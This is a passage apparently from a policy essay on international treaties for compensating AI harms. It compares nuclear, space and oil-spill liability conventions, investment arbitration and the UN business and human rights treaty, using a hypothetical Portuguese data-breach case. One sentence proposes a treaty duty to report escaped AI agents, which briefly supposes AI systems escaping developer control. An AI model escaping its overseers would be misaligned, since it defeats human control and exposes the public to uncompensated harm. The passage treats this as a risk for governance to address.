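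Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The power to pause development resembles an urgent court order, but technical experts could probably use it faster than judges. The researchers' summary of the treaty mentions no court, compensation fund or private right to claim. Their review covers scientific consensus, standards, audits, verification and incentives, but has no heading for compensation.

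Trout's plan would give victims a claim backed by insurance, but it is a proposal to lawmakers and would not create an international court. Tran examines compensation funds without proposing a specific institution. No prominent proposal appears to combine a power to pause development with a right for injured people to seek compensation, although a single treaty could easily contain both. An inspector's decision to pause a test would also give later claimants useful evidence of what the developer knew.

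### The UN treaty on business and human rights

Since 2014, UN members have been negotiating a text that is the closest thing to a general treaty on corporate liability. The Human Rights Council started the process by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. China voted in favour and the United States against.

The draft would require each member state to regulate companies, make them legally liable and open its own courts to the people they harm. It would not create an international court for victims. The 2021 version let victims sue where the harm occurred or where the company was based. It also provided for an international fund to assist victims and directed judges to avoid *forum non conveniens*, the doctrine OpenAI is using to move the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada. The Portuguese patients would benefit from such rules if the United States joined, which is very unlikely.

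After the October 2025 session, the chair of the talks said he intended to finish the treaty within two years (ESCR-Net, *UN treaty on business and human rights*, 2026). Negotiators met again in Geneva in October 2026 (Friends of the Earth International, *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*). ESCR-Net said after consultations in May that the chair plans a revised draft for 2027, so the two-year target looks optimistic. Germany, like the EU, has meanwhile been weakening its corporate due diligence law (Uribe Terán, *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, 2026).

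### Consent, secrecy and speed

A liability treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries with the most capable developers. Tran thinks their rivalry would make agreement difficult, since each fears giving the other an advantage. But the United States joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, whose rules fitted its existing law and protected American suppliers from lawsuits abroad. AI companies facing claims in dozens of countries might likewise accept strict liability in exchange for a cap on damages and a single court to hear the claims. China belongs to none of the nuclear liability conventions but has put similar principles into its own law, according to WNTI.

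Governments and developers would also resist showing their models to foreign inspectors. The United States and China both accept inspections of private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires inspectors to protect trade secrets. Under a similar compromise, an AI inspector might need only the logs and network settings of a test, not the model's weights.

Speed is a harder problem. Members of the Paris Convention agreed in 2004 to raise the minimum liability cap from about €6 million to €700 million, but the change took effect only in 2022. NEA's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) attributes the delay partly to an EU requirement that its members ratify together and partly to long talks with insurers. Governments can move faster after a disaster, at least when little money is at stake. Five months after Chernobyl,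 they adopted a convention requiring states to warn one another of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. Revised liability rules took another 11 years to negotiate. An AI treaty could likewise start with a duty to report escaped agents and add compensation later.

### Investment arbitration

A country that restricts a foreign AI developer may have to defend itself before an international tribunal. Thousands of investment treaties protect foreign companies from expropriation and unfair treatment, and many let a company take the host government to binding arbitration. Under these treaties, an AI developer already has better access to international justice than anyone it harms.

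Companies' claims against governments have had mixed results. Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company, claimed billions from Germany for closing its nuclear plants early. It dropped the case in 2021 under a settlement that paid it about €1.4 billion, although Germany's constitutional court had also found that it deserved compensation. The tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette-packaging rules, lost in 2016, and had to pay $7 million towards the government's costs. The arbitrators accepted that Uruguay could protect public health without proving exactly how effective each measure would be. That reasoning would help a government acting on uncertain evidence about AI.

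Portugal is relatively safe from investment claims by American AI developers because it has no investment treaty with the United States. A developer couldn't easily sue through an Irish subsidiary, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled against investor arbitration under treaties between member states. Poland, which does have a treaty with the United States, is more exposed. A new AI treaty could bar such claims against its members' safety measures, as a Pacific trade agreement did for tobacco, but it could not cancel their existing agreements with countries that stayed out.

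### Market access without the United States or China

A treaty can affect companies from countries that refuse to join if its members control access to a market the companies want. The international rules on oil spills work this way. A large tanker must carry proof of insurance to enter a member's port, even if it sails under a non-member's flag. The United States never joined, but American ships still need the insurance when they carry oil to Europe. A shipowner is strictly liable up to a cap, and a separate fund, financed by companies that receive oil, pays for some of the damage above it. Victims sue where the pollution occurred and can claim directly from the insurer.

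Members of an AI treaty could require similar insurance before a developer sold its models in their countries. The policy would have to cover the company's tests worldwide, including those of unreleased models. If the EU, Britain, Japan and a few other large markets joined, most frontier developers would probably buy the cover. Victims could then sue a solvent insurer in their own courts, without having to enforce a judgment in California. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader trade measure, under which members would refuse imports made with AI from countries that did not meet international safety standards.

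This approach has weaknesses. A developer that sold nothing in the member countries could ignore it, as Clearview has ignored European fines, and people could still download free models from anywhere. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs. Liability caps can also be far too low. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002 and caused more than €1 billion of damage, but the shipowner's insurance and the fund together provided only about €172 million.

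### The Portuguese example under the space and nuclear models

Suppose Portugal and the United States had both joined an AI treaty copied from either the space convention or the Paris Convention.

| | Space model | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The United States | The developer, through its insurer |
| Who claims | Portugal | The patients, the hospitals and the records firm |
| Where | Diplomatic talks, then a claims commission | Probably a court in California |
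| Payment for the €40 million loss | Up to the full amount, but about €20 million at the Cosmos 954 rate | Up to the full amount |
| Payment for a €1 trillion disaster | No limit, but the award would be a recommendation | €700 million, unless the cap were higher |

The nuclear model would be much better for the patients in this case, because they could claim for themselves and the insurance would easily cover their loss. Under the space model, they would depend on their government to claim, bargain well and pass on the money. The convention doesn't oblige a government to share what it receives.

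The exposed password would also affect the two claims differently. Under the space convention, a launching state can reduce what it owes if it proves gross negligence by the claimant state or anyone that state represents. The United States could try to use the records firm's mistake against Portugal's whole claim, including the patients' share. The original Vienna Convention lets a court reduce only the compensation of the person who was grossly negligent, so the firm might receive less but the patients would not. However, the nuclear conventions make only the operator liable, so the patients would lose their separate claim against the firm for its poor security.

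Under the space model, the developer would pay nothing unless the United States made it reimburse the government. Under the nuclear model, victims of the €1 trillion disaster would bear more than 99.9% of the loss. Governments could combine the two models, as the nuclear conventions partly do, by making the developer's insurer pay first and the developer's home state pay the rest. The United States would then have to accept unlimited liability for a private company's mistake, which it has never done for its own nuclear industry.
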